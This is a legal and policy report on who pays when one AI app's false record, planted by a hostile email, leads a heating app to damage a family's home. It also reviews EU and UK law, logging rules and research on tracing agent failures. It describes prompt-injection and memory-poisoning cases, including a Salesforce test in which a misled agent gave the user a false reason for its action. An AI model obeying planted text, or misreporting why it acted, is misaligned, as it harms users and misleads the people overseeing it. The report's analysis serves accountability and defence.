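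English courts also restrict claims for purely financial loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that batch, but not the profit on batches it couldn't start. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* identifies professional negligence and negligent misstatement as possible grounds for a claim when AI causes economic harm. The business in variant (b) could argue that the note approving the invoice was a negligent misstatement, but it would have to show that the mail app's maker had taken responsibility for the note's accuracy, which most makers' terms deny.

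The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. According to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, Northern Ireland will adopt the EU directive sooner, by 9 December 2026. For some time, people in Northern Ireland could therefore claim for a defective app under rules that expressly cover software, while people in England could not be sure that their rules cover it.

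The government is also pursuing a second line of reform. Its budget of 28 October 2026 promised a consultation next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the Commission's work. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, calls it the first formal pledge of its kind by a British government, and notes that ministers have not said whether they want compensation claims, duties on software companies or both. The pledge comes after an attack on Jaguar Land Rover that cost the British economy an estimated 1.9 billion pounds. Much of that loss was of a kind that product liability law doesn't cover, so this consultation may matter more than the Commission's to the business with the false invoice.

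## Proving which layer caused the harm

Liability rules help the family only if someone can establish what happened. Under the EU's product liability directive, for example, the family must connect the burst pipes to a defect in at least one company's product. On the morning after the frost, they know only that the heating was off.

### Why the cause is hard to see

The false note looks like any other note in the store. The email that led to it may have arrived a week before the frost, and someone in the family may have deleted it since.

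The note alone does not show where it came from. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that different inputs can lead an AI system to the same output, so it is difficult to trace an output to a single source. A note that the family is away until Sunday could come from a hostile email, a neighbour's message about her own holiday, or a mistake by the model with no outside cause.

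Models also vary from run to run. If an investigator put the same email through the mail app again, the app might save a false note, a correct one or none at all. One rerun proves little, but many could help show whether a safer model would have prevented the damage. Suppose the mail app's model obeys this email in a share *p* of runs and a rival model obeys it in a smaller share *q*. The rival would then obey in at most *q/p* of the cases where the first model obeys. Given that the first model did obey, the chance that the rival would have refused is at least 1 − *q/p*. If *p* is 30% and *q* is 3%, that chance is at least 90%. If *q* is 20%, it could be as low as one in three, which would probably not persuade a court. The test also requires the original email, the rest of the prompt and the same version of the model, and perhaps nobody kept all of them.

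### The accountability horizon

Each company also sees only part of the chain. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call this limit the company's accountability horizon. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but it may know nothing about the data flows beyond that. One of their examples is a home thermostat that uses data from a national weather service, which takes readings from other people's thermometers.

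The heating company deals directly with the platform and the model provider. The mail app is two steps away, beyond the platform, and the stranger who sent the email is three. A false statement can travel all three steps, but the heating company can see only one or two of them.

The horizon also affects which records a company keeps. Cobbe and colleagues note that a company may not know who will ask it to account for its actions, so it may not know what information to keep. The heating company might log every command to the boiler but discard the note that prompted the command, because nobody told it the note could matter.

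Later work shows that the horizon can fall within a single request to a model. *Position is Power* (2025) examines system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. Several companies in a chain can each add instructions, and each can see only its own. So the mail app's maker may not know everything the model read along with the email. Reed and colleagues add that suppliers often don't share what they know about risks, most likely for commercial reasons, and may not realise that they have created a risk.

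According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, current protocols for connecting agents can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The map of the AI supply chain by Cen and colleagues, which draws on more than 13,000 public documents, can reveal ties that a company cannot see for itself, but it could not show that one family had connected a mail app to a heating app.

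### The evidence that would settle the case

Five pieces of evidence would answer most of the factual questions about the frozen pipes.

| Evidence | What it would show | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| A log of who wrote the note | That the mail app wrote it, when, and which records it overwrote | The platform |
| The text the mail app read | Whether the note came from a hostile email or a misread genuine one | The family or their email provider, and the mail app's maker if it keeps prompts |
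| The permissions in force | Whether the family or a default setting let the apps write and act without asking | The platform, and each app's maker for its own settings |
| The model version | Which model read the email, so that a later test uses the same one | The model provider, and the mail app's maker if it records the version |
| The heating app's reason for acting | Whether it relied on the note or on a timer, a sensor or someone's command | The heating company |

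The second item distinguishes the attack from variant (a), in which the mail app misreads a genuine booking. The first and last items would look the same in both cases.

An ordinary log may not connect the note to the boiler. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) explains that a log of an agent's tool calls records events and times, but not which data led to which action. The platform's log might show that the heating app read forty notes at 21:58 and turned the boiler off at 22:00. To prove that one note caused the change, the heating company would have to record which notes its app used to make the decision.

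*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the AI agent OpenClaw, found a similar gap. An investigator can often follow a session from the user's request through the agent's reasoning to its actions, but OpenClaw does not permanently store the full text that the model received at each point. Even a complete copy would not guarantee a single explanation, because the model's decisions vary.

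The reason an AI system gives for its own action is also weak evidence. In the Salesforce test described earlier, an agent told the user it was checking for a conflict with existing business, when a planted note had led it to do so. The heating app's reason would be more reliable if ordinary code had made the decision, such as a fixed rule that lowers the temperature whenever a note lists the home as empty.

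*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that records can support an assessment of liability only if they show who controlled each part of a workflow, what evidence was available, and when someone could have intervened. The times could matter a great deal to the heating company. If its app read the note at noon and the pipes froze at four the next morning, the company had sixteen hours to message the family through its app.

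### How well people and models trace failures

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether AI can find the cause of a failure in systems where several agents work together. They collected 184 failed attempts by 127 such systems to answer real-world questions. Three experts labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step in each attempt. The decisive step is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

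The experts spent between 23 and 31 hours each and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models, mainly GPT-4o, then read each log whole, one step at a time, or by repeatedly halving it. The best method for identifying the agent at fault was right just over half the time, and the best for identifying the step was right about one time in seven. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

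Some of those failures came from poor records, because the logs contained what each agent had produced but not what it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that developers could not reliably trace at least 21% of the 184 failures from such logs. They collected 220 new failures with the inputs, outputs and system design recorded, then tested an AI investigator with some of that information removed. Without the inputs and the design, the share of faulty steps it found fell from 30% to 17%.

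Better methods also help. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps forwards and backwards through the map. On the original 184 failures, it found the right step 52.7% of the time, against 43.5% for the best of seven other methods using the same model. The table gives the strongest results.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
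|---|---:|---:|
| Original 184 failures, best methods of 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Same 184 failures, DeFA, October 2026 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| 220 failures with full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Same 220 failures without inputs or system design | 54% | 17% |
| 300 failures from Who&When Pro, DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The last row is the least useful guide to real accidents. *ReCast* (2026) reports that each of the 12,326 failures in the Who&When Pro collection was produced by inserting one error into a run that had succeeded. This makes the true cause certain, but the insertion can leave traces in the wording. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple program that looked at the wording of each step separately. It found 95% to 100% of the errors in two of the collection's systems.

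Xu and Gao also trained language models on the labels from one of those systems. These models scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when harmless reasoning was added after the error. Models not trained on the labels lost at most 9 points. DeFA does not train on them either, so its score may be mostly genuine, but its 52.7% on naturally occurring failures is still the safer figure.

Even experts can disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 logs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one analyst might blame an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another would accept that decision. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports closer agreement on 486 other failures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its annotators scored 0.91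 on runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding tasks averaging 120 steps.

Much of the disagreement is about what each agent should have done, and perfect records would not settle that in the worked case. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the mail app made the decisive error, because saving the false note was the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the pipes. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the failure to a later component if it had the job of catching the error and missed it. Under their rule, the heating app is responsible if checking the note was its job. A court has to decide whose job it was to check the note before a tracing tool can help.

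The investigator in the experiments also has an advantage over the family, because each log comes from one system and is in one place, while four companies hold the records of the frozen pipes. Automated tracing may be more useful to a platform or regulator looking for patterns. In one system, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent that failed most often, although they were often wrong about individual failures.

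### What a court can order and presume

The European Union's product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), has two articles for claimants who cannot see how a product works. Mondaq's *Defective by design* calls the stronger right to disclosure the directive's most significant innovation.

Under Article 9, a family that presents enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible can ask the court to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which should prevent the heating company from handing over only raw logs. A defendant can ask for the family's evidence too, such as their settings or the email.

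The article covers only the parties to the case and the evidence they have. If the family sues only the heating company, the directive does not give the family access to the platform's log. They may also have to sue the platform to find out who wrote the note, unless national law lets courts order disclosure from third parties.

Under Article 10, the family bears the burden of proof, but courts must presume a defect or a causal link in certain circumstances. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

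| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after an order | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
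| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

These rules help most against the heating company. Frozen pipes are a typical result of an app wrongly turning off the heat, so once the family shows that the app was defective, the court should presume the causal link. Burst pipes are not a typical result of a defect in a mail app, so the family would have to rely on the last row. The preamble lists machine learning as a possible source of complexity, and under it claimants need not explain an AI system's inner workings. If the platform's log shows that the mail app wrote the false note before the heat went off, the family has a good argument that a causal link is likely. The family would probably need the repeated tests described above to use the same row against the model provider.

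Disclosure also gives companies an advantage if they keep no logs, because they then have none to disclose. The directive reduces this advantage where another law requires logging. According to its preamble, a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation breaks a mandatory safety rule, so a court should presume it defective. This presumption therefore covers only products that are legally required to have logging.

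### Which laws require a log

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help identify risks, support monitoring after sale and let deployers check how the system operates. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as amended in July 2026. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, subject to other laws such as data protection law. These duties start in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment.

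They would cover the ranking tool in variant (c), but probably not the family's heating app. Even for the ranking tool, the Act does not clearly require a log of where each input came from. It does require systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data to log the input that led to a match, but it has no equivalent rule for a record that lowers a job applicant's ranking.

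The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to what the family needs. It requires products to record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to it, where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes this applicable. Users must be able to opt out. From December 2027, a platform that sells an assistant as a product could have to log changes to the shared store. A regulator could reasonably say that such a log is of little use if it doesn't record which app made each change.

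But the Act does not specify that the log must name the app, or require a record of the email or other source behind a note. The Act may not cover platforms that work only in a browser. So none of the three laws expressly requires a platform to record which app wrote what.

The Cyber Resilience Act's other records help less. Its component list covers the software inside a product, so the heating app's list would not include the mail app. Authorities can ask for the list, but the manufacturer does not have to publish it. Incident reports go to the authorities, and the final report on a severe incident must give the likely root cause. The family could ask a court to order the company to disclose its copy, but the report will exist only if the company noticed the incident and had to report it.

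The family has three years to sue under the product liability directive, but the AI Act only requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. A company could comply with the AI Act and still delete the relevant record two and a half years before the family's deadline.

### Privacy and cost

A log that could show which layer caused the harm would also describe much of the family's life. It could reveal when the house was empty, who wrote to the parents and which apps they used. *Accountability Capture* (2025) raises similar concerns about surveillance and privacy when records are kept to make AI systems accountable. The log would also be a security risk. The thieves in the Drift case searched stolen customer records for passwords, and a central log of everything that every app read would be an attractive target.

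These are good reasons not to keep every prompt for three years, but weaker reasons not to attach a short provenance label to each record. The label could give the app, the time, the permission used and the type of source, such as an email from outside the household. It could also include a digital fingerprint of the email, a short code computed from its text. If the family still had the email, an investigator could recompute the code to confirm that the app had read that message, and the platform would not need to store the email.

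A rough calculation suggests that labels would need little storage. If a household's apps write 200 records a day and each label takes 500 bytes, the labels would fill about 37 megabytes a year. Keeping all the text that the model read for each record, at 200 kilobytes a record, would take about 15 gigabytes a year for one household, and the platform would have to protect all of it. Labels do have other drawbacks, since every app maker would have to supply the source accurately, and a careless or dishonest one might not. The platform can confirm the app's name and the time, but it may have to rely on the app for the source.

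A log also has to be available to the people who need it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public items about AI agents and found traces of actions much easier to inspect than ways to recover from errors or contest them. It warns that a system that only records its actions can leave users to detect and prove errors after it is too late to intervene. A page in the assistant listing recent notes and their sources would let the family spot a false one before the frost, and would take little work to add once the labels existed.

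Data protection law may be the rejected applicant's best route to evidence. The directive's disclosure rules do not help her, because the directive does not cover her loss. But a note saying she has withdrawn is personal data about her, so the EU's data protection regulation lets her ask the employer for a copy and any available information about its source. Cobbe and colleagues report that the EU's Court of Justice has confirmed a person's right to know who received their data, although a company that does not know the recipients can name only categories of recipient. Similarly, if nobody recorded that the note came from a rival's email, the employer can truthfully answer that it does not know the source.

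## Should the platform answer for what its apps do to each other?

If nobody records that a note came from a stranger's email, the family can't prove it afterwards and the heating app can't allow for it beforehand. The platform could keep that record for every app on its service. Lawyers, regulators and companies disagree about whether the law should make it do so, and about whether it should pay when one app harms a user through another. The case for a platform duty runs like this:

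1. Only the platform has a relationship with both the app that writes a record and the app that acts on it.
2. The platform decides what each app may read and change.
3. It can label and separate data for all its apps at once.
4. It makes money from the connections between them.
5. It should therefore have a duty to stop one app's data from doing harm through another, and should pay if it fails.

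### A relationship with both apps

The mail app's maker and the heating company have no contract with each other, but both have accepted the platform's terms. The false note also passes through the platform's store on its way from one app to the other.

However, apps can share data outside the platform, and a platform cannot label data it never handles. The mail app's maker could send the family's travel dates straight to the heating company's servers, or both apps could read a calendar that another company runs. In the Claude Desktop flaw, Google held the planted calendar entry and Anthropic supplied the assistant that acted on it.

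The law could limit the duty to data in the platform's own store, but a platform could then avoid the duty by encouraging app makers to exchange data directly. This would make its assistant less useful, since the assistant relies largely on access to the apps' data, but a small platform might still accept that. The duty would work better if it also covered connections that the platform arranges between apps, wherever the data goes.

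### Permissions and app review

The platform grants permissions and chooses the default settings, so it could have prevented the mail app from overwriting the family's own records, which an app for filing email has little need to do. No other company in the stack could have imposed that limit on the app from outside.

The same power can hurt competitors. Many platforms make their own apps, and a platform that has to pay for other companies' mistakes could cite that liability as a reason to reject a rival's mail app. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether safety was the real reason. The platform could also approve its own app quickly, because it already has the code and the test results, while a two-person company waited for a decision.

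The risk that a platform will abuse its discretion is a strong objection to requiring it to vet every app. The objection is much weaker against a rule that applies automatically to all apps, such as a ban on apps overwriting records they did not create. The platform has no discretion to abuse if its own mail app has to obey the same rule.

### Labels without judging the truth

One labelling system can protect every pair of apps, which is why the platform's measure gave the lowest total cost in the earlier numerical example. An objection to holding the platform responsible is that it can't judge whether a record is true. It does not know whether the family is away, and most families would not want it to investigate. If it had to pay for every false record, it might block useful notes or monitor households more closely.

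A label can avoid this problem because it shows where a record came from without indicating whether the record is true. The heating company can then decide how much evidence it needs before turning off a boiler in winter.

The misread date in variant (a) shows that a label needs more than the sender's identity. The booking came from a genuine travel company, so a label naming only that company might make the heating app trust the wrong date more. A better label would add that the mail app had extracted the date from the text and that nobody in the family had confirmed it. In both versions of the accident, the heating app could then ask the family before acting.

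Isolation is less useful here, because a heating app has a good reason to read the family's travel plans.

### Profit and the incentive to take care

Profit is the weakest reason to hold the platform responsible, because all four companies gain from connected apps. It does give the platform a way to pay for safeguards, since the platform can spread the cost over every household and app maker on its service.

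If the platform pays for all the harm, though, the app makers may take less care. A heating company that expected the platform to compensate the owner of every frozen house would have little reason to spend money on a warning message. The platform could recover its payments from careless makers, but some will have no money or will have disappeared.

The four premises therefore support requiring the platform to do what only it can do, but they give weaker support to making it pay for all the damage that follows. If the platform labelled the note correctly and the heating app ignored the label, the heating company, which understood the boiler, made the last mistake.

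### Rules that make platforms open up

A platform may also have a legal duty to give other companies access to its system. Under Article 6(7) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" must give other companies free and effective access to the operating-system features that their own services use. Gatekeepers may take only "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the system's integrity.

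The Commission has become more willing to accept safety as a reason for limiting access. In 2025 it set the conditions for Apple's interoperability with connected devices such as smartwatches (EU Reporter, 2026). According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission reasoned that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for refusing access, leaving only integrity. Apple could not turn a company away for lack of trust, because trust is subjective and outsiders cannot verify it.

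Google got more leeway in a decision of 16 July 2026. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) lists 11 Android features that Google must open to rival AI assistants, with most of the work due by 1 August 2027. One feature gives an assistant central access to data that apps have stored on the phone, if the apps and the user have agreed to share it. Another lets the assistant carry out tasks in those apps, such as sending a message or scheduling a meeting.

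Both are among five sensitive features for which Google may require rival assistants to meet privacy, security and integrity standards. Independent certifiers will assess applicants alongside Google, and each assessment must finish within four weeks. According to Wolters Kluwer's article, an assistant may also have to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". If Google has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm, it may temporarily suspend a certified assistant.

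The article criticises this as a return to the discretion that the Commission had denied Apple. The five restricted features are almost exactly the ones a rival most needs to compete, and a regulator can't measure "adequately hardened" as easily as it can test a technical interface. The criticism of the wording is fair, but an assistant that reads messages and acts on them can do more damage than a watch, so treating the two differently is reasonable.

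A public standard could leave Google less discretion. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a think-tank briefing published before the decision, proposed open access at the level of ordinary apps, with deeper system access only for products certified under the Cyber Resilience Act. Certification would be weak evidence that an assistant handles false records safely, because the Act barely addresses one app passing a false statement to another. The Commission cites the Act as one of the safeguards for its Android decision, but the Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027, four months after Google must open most of the features.

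The decision also makes it harder to say which company is the platform. From 2027, a family could keep its apps' data on an Android phone and let another company's assistant read the data and operate the heating app. Google would control access to the data, and the other company would control what the assistant did with it. Neither could protect the family alone, because Google would have to pass on the source of each record and the assistant's maker would have to take that source into account.

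Labels fit the Digital Markets Act better than app review does. If Google labelled every record the same way, including records from its own Gmail, no rival would lose access. Google could probably also require confirmation before drastic actions, as long as the same rule applied to its own assistant, Gemini. The decision bars Google from making access unnecessarily cumbersome for others.

Household assistants may not have to open up to outside apps. In *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, Göhsl (2025) considers it "by no means certain" that the Digital Markets Act applies to AI agents. CERRE's *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* argues that the Act's category of "virtual assistant" can plausibly include them. The Commission did not need to settle this in the Android case because it was regulating a phone's operating system. The provider of an assistant that runs on its own speaker or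 in a browser may still be free to reject any app.

### Marketplaces that must know their traders

Online marketplaces also bring strangers together, and the EU's Digital Services Act gives them limited duties. A marketplace must identify its traders before they sell to consumers. The web agency XICTRON says it must collect and check details such as the trader's address, company registration and VAT number. If it doubts them, it must suspend the listing until the trader resolves the matter. A marketplace that learns it has hosted an illegal product must also notify people who bought it in the previous six months.

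If assistant platforms checked the identities of app makers, the family would have a company to sue, which matters since the makers of connector servers can vanish within days. Those checks would not have saved the pipes, because the mail app's maker was genuine and the attacker had no account with the platform. The notification duty is a more useful model. A platform that discovered an app saving false notes could warn every household whose other apps might have relied on them.

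There is little evidence yet on how much these duties reduce harm. Freshfields reports that the Commission has opened formal proceedings against several very large marketplaces and sent them many requests for information, including on whether they can trace their traders.

### Payment firms that must refund fraud victims

Britain has gone further with its payment firms, and economists have measured the results. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money to an account the victim doesn't control. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's own firm pays the refund, normally within five business days, and the firm that received the money bears half the cost. As in the frozen pipes case, the culprit has usually gone, leaving two companies that handled the transaction. The regulator set each firm's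 share in advance so that victims don't have to wait for the firms to settle who owes what.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compared the first year of the scheme with 2023. The value of scams in the main domestic payment system fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The scheme still doesn't cover some losses, including those from payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

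The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had no comparison group. The best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that firms receiving stolen money had rarely paid anything before it, and those with the highest rates of incoming fraud then made the largest cuts. The five firms with the highest rates cut them by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by 23% at most, and some did not cut them at all.

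The firms' extra costs for prevention, handling claims and reporting were £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. But some fraud may have moved to foreign accounts, which the rule does not cover. Losses from scams using those accounts grew by £39 million a year. In a less favourable calculation, Frontier Economics counted all of that growth as a cost of the rule, and added £18 million to the benefits for a likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported. The result was between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the scheme has done more good than harm, since fraud would probably have increased without it.

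The reimbursement scheme offers some evidence on whether protected parties take less care. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence of reckless behaviour by consumers. In the year to March 2026, firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). The evidence is weak because only 24% of consumers surveyed in January 2025 knew the policy existed. Firms also told Frontier Economics that the exception for careless customers was hard to use.

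The firms' behaviour is more relevant to app makers. The sending and receiving firms each had to bear half of a refunded loss, and they strengthened their checks on outgoing and incoming payments. In the earlier cost example, nobody acted when four companies shared the loss equally. Bearing half was evidently enough to make many payment firms act, so a platform and a reader app that each bore half might both stay careful.

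Binding rules also worked better than voluntary ones. Under the code that preceded the scheme, members refunded 68% of losses in 2023, while firms outside it refunded 17%, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee. The regulator also began publishing fraud figures for the largest banking groups in 2023, but Frontier Economics found little evidence that this changed what firms did. A duty to keep and publish records may achieve little unless failures also cost money.

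The scheme's main weakness is that it charges only payment firms. About 30% of the fraud by value starts on online platforms and another 31% with calls and texts. The regulator now wants technology and telecoms companies to do more. A rule that charged only the heating company would have a similar weakness, because the harm appears there but the false note comes from elsewhere.

The scheme might not provide a remedy in variant (b), even in Britain. It covers individuals, charities and very small businesses that a criminal has deceived into authorising a payment. If a payment app pays a false invoice by itself, the payment firm could argue that nobody was deceived into authorising anything.

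### Rival proposals and the worked case

The table applies six proposals to the family's 18,000-euro loss. It treats each as the only rule, although a legislature could combine them.

| Proposal | The attacker's email | The misread date |
|---|---|---|
| Platform must isolate, label and log data | Platform pays if the note carried no sign of its outside source | Platform pays if nothing showed that the date was the mail app's own reading |
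| Whoever controls the failing layer pays | Disputed between all four companies | Mail app's maker pays |
| Collective liability with recourse | Family collects everything from one company, and the companies divide the cost | The same, with most of the cost probably ending with the mail app's maker |
| Duties on model providers | Provider pays if its model resisted planted text less well than the law required | Provider pays nothing, because the app's own code misread the date |
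| Compulsory insurance or a fund | Insurer or fund pays | Insurer or fund pays |
| Contract alone | Family recovers what the terms allow, perhaps 240 euros | The same |

The narrow platform duty draws on voluntary advice from security agencies and the industry group CoSAI. No prominent sponsor has yet backed a binding duty limited to these three measures. The duty's advantage is that the platform can know in advance whether it has complied. But if the platform has complied, the family gets nothing from it and needs another rule to recover from the app makers.

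Hilbert comes closest to the view that whoever controls the failing layer should pay. He would trace a harm through the layers of an AI system and set each company's share of the damages according to how foreseeable its choices made the harm. Under this approach, variant (a) is easy to resolve if the mail app's maker still exists and can pay. The attack is much harder, because the family would have to wait while a court decided which layer had failed.

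Collective liability puts that delay on the companies. The EU's product liability directive already works this way for companies whose products were defective, and Hilbert accepts collective liability where nobody can separate the contributions to a harm. Mozilla's proposal for shared liability would also require the victim to show fault. The British refund scheme goes further than any of these, because the victim does not have to prove that either firm did anything wrong. Copying it for assistants would mean fixing shares for the platform and the reader app in advance, which would be quick but sometimes unfair to a heating company that had taken every reasonable precaution.

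Reed and colleagues want regulators to reach model developers as well as the businesses that use AI. Their objection to putting every duty on one company is also a good argument against making the platform pay for everything. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights likewise wants large developers to have less freedom to pass liability down the chain. A legal standard for resisting planted text could help with the attacker's email, but not with a faulty line of code in the mail app.

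For losses that nobody can trace, Hilbert looks to three American arrangements. Companies that contribute to a polluted site are each liable for a share of the clean-up, unless they can show otherwise. Nuclear operators must contribute to a common insurance pool. A tax on every vaccine dose pays for a fund that compensates people with injuries after vaccination, and roughly three in five of its awards are settlements that leave open whether the vaccine was to blame. A similar fund could pay the family without anyone proving how the false note got into the store.

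The cost per household might be small. If one household in 10,000 suffered an 18,000-euro loss each year, a levy of 1.80 euros per household would cover the payments, before administration. But a flat levy charges careful and careless companies the same amount, so it gives them no reason to improve. Insurance could avoid this if insurers had enough data to price each company's risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability will discourage people from using AI agents unless the responsible companies can insure against that liability.

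Few people argue that contracts alone are enough, but they are the default wherever the law sets no other rule. *Law at the Speed of AI* also comes closest to a systematic version of this approach, with a proposal to attach machine-readable contracts to AI agents and check them before each action. The scheme depends on a legal register of agents, so it needs the state as well as contracts. One limit is that it doesn't cover participants outside the framework, such as the stranger who sent the email. In the EU, relying on contracts alone is an option only for losses outside the liability directive, such as the business's 40,000 euros in variant (b).

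The rejected applicant in variant (c) would gain most from the narrow platform duty. A fund or refund scheme has to pay a specific amount, and nobody can say what her lost chance was worth. A label showing that her withdrawal came from someone else's email could have prompted the employer to check with her before the ranking was final.
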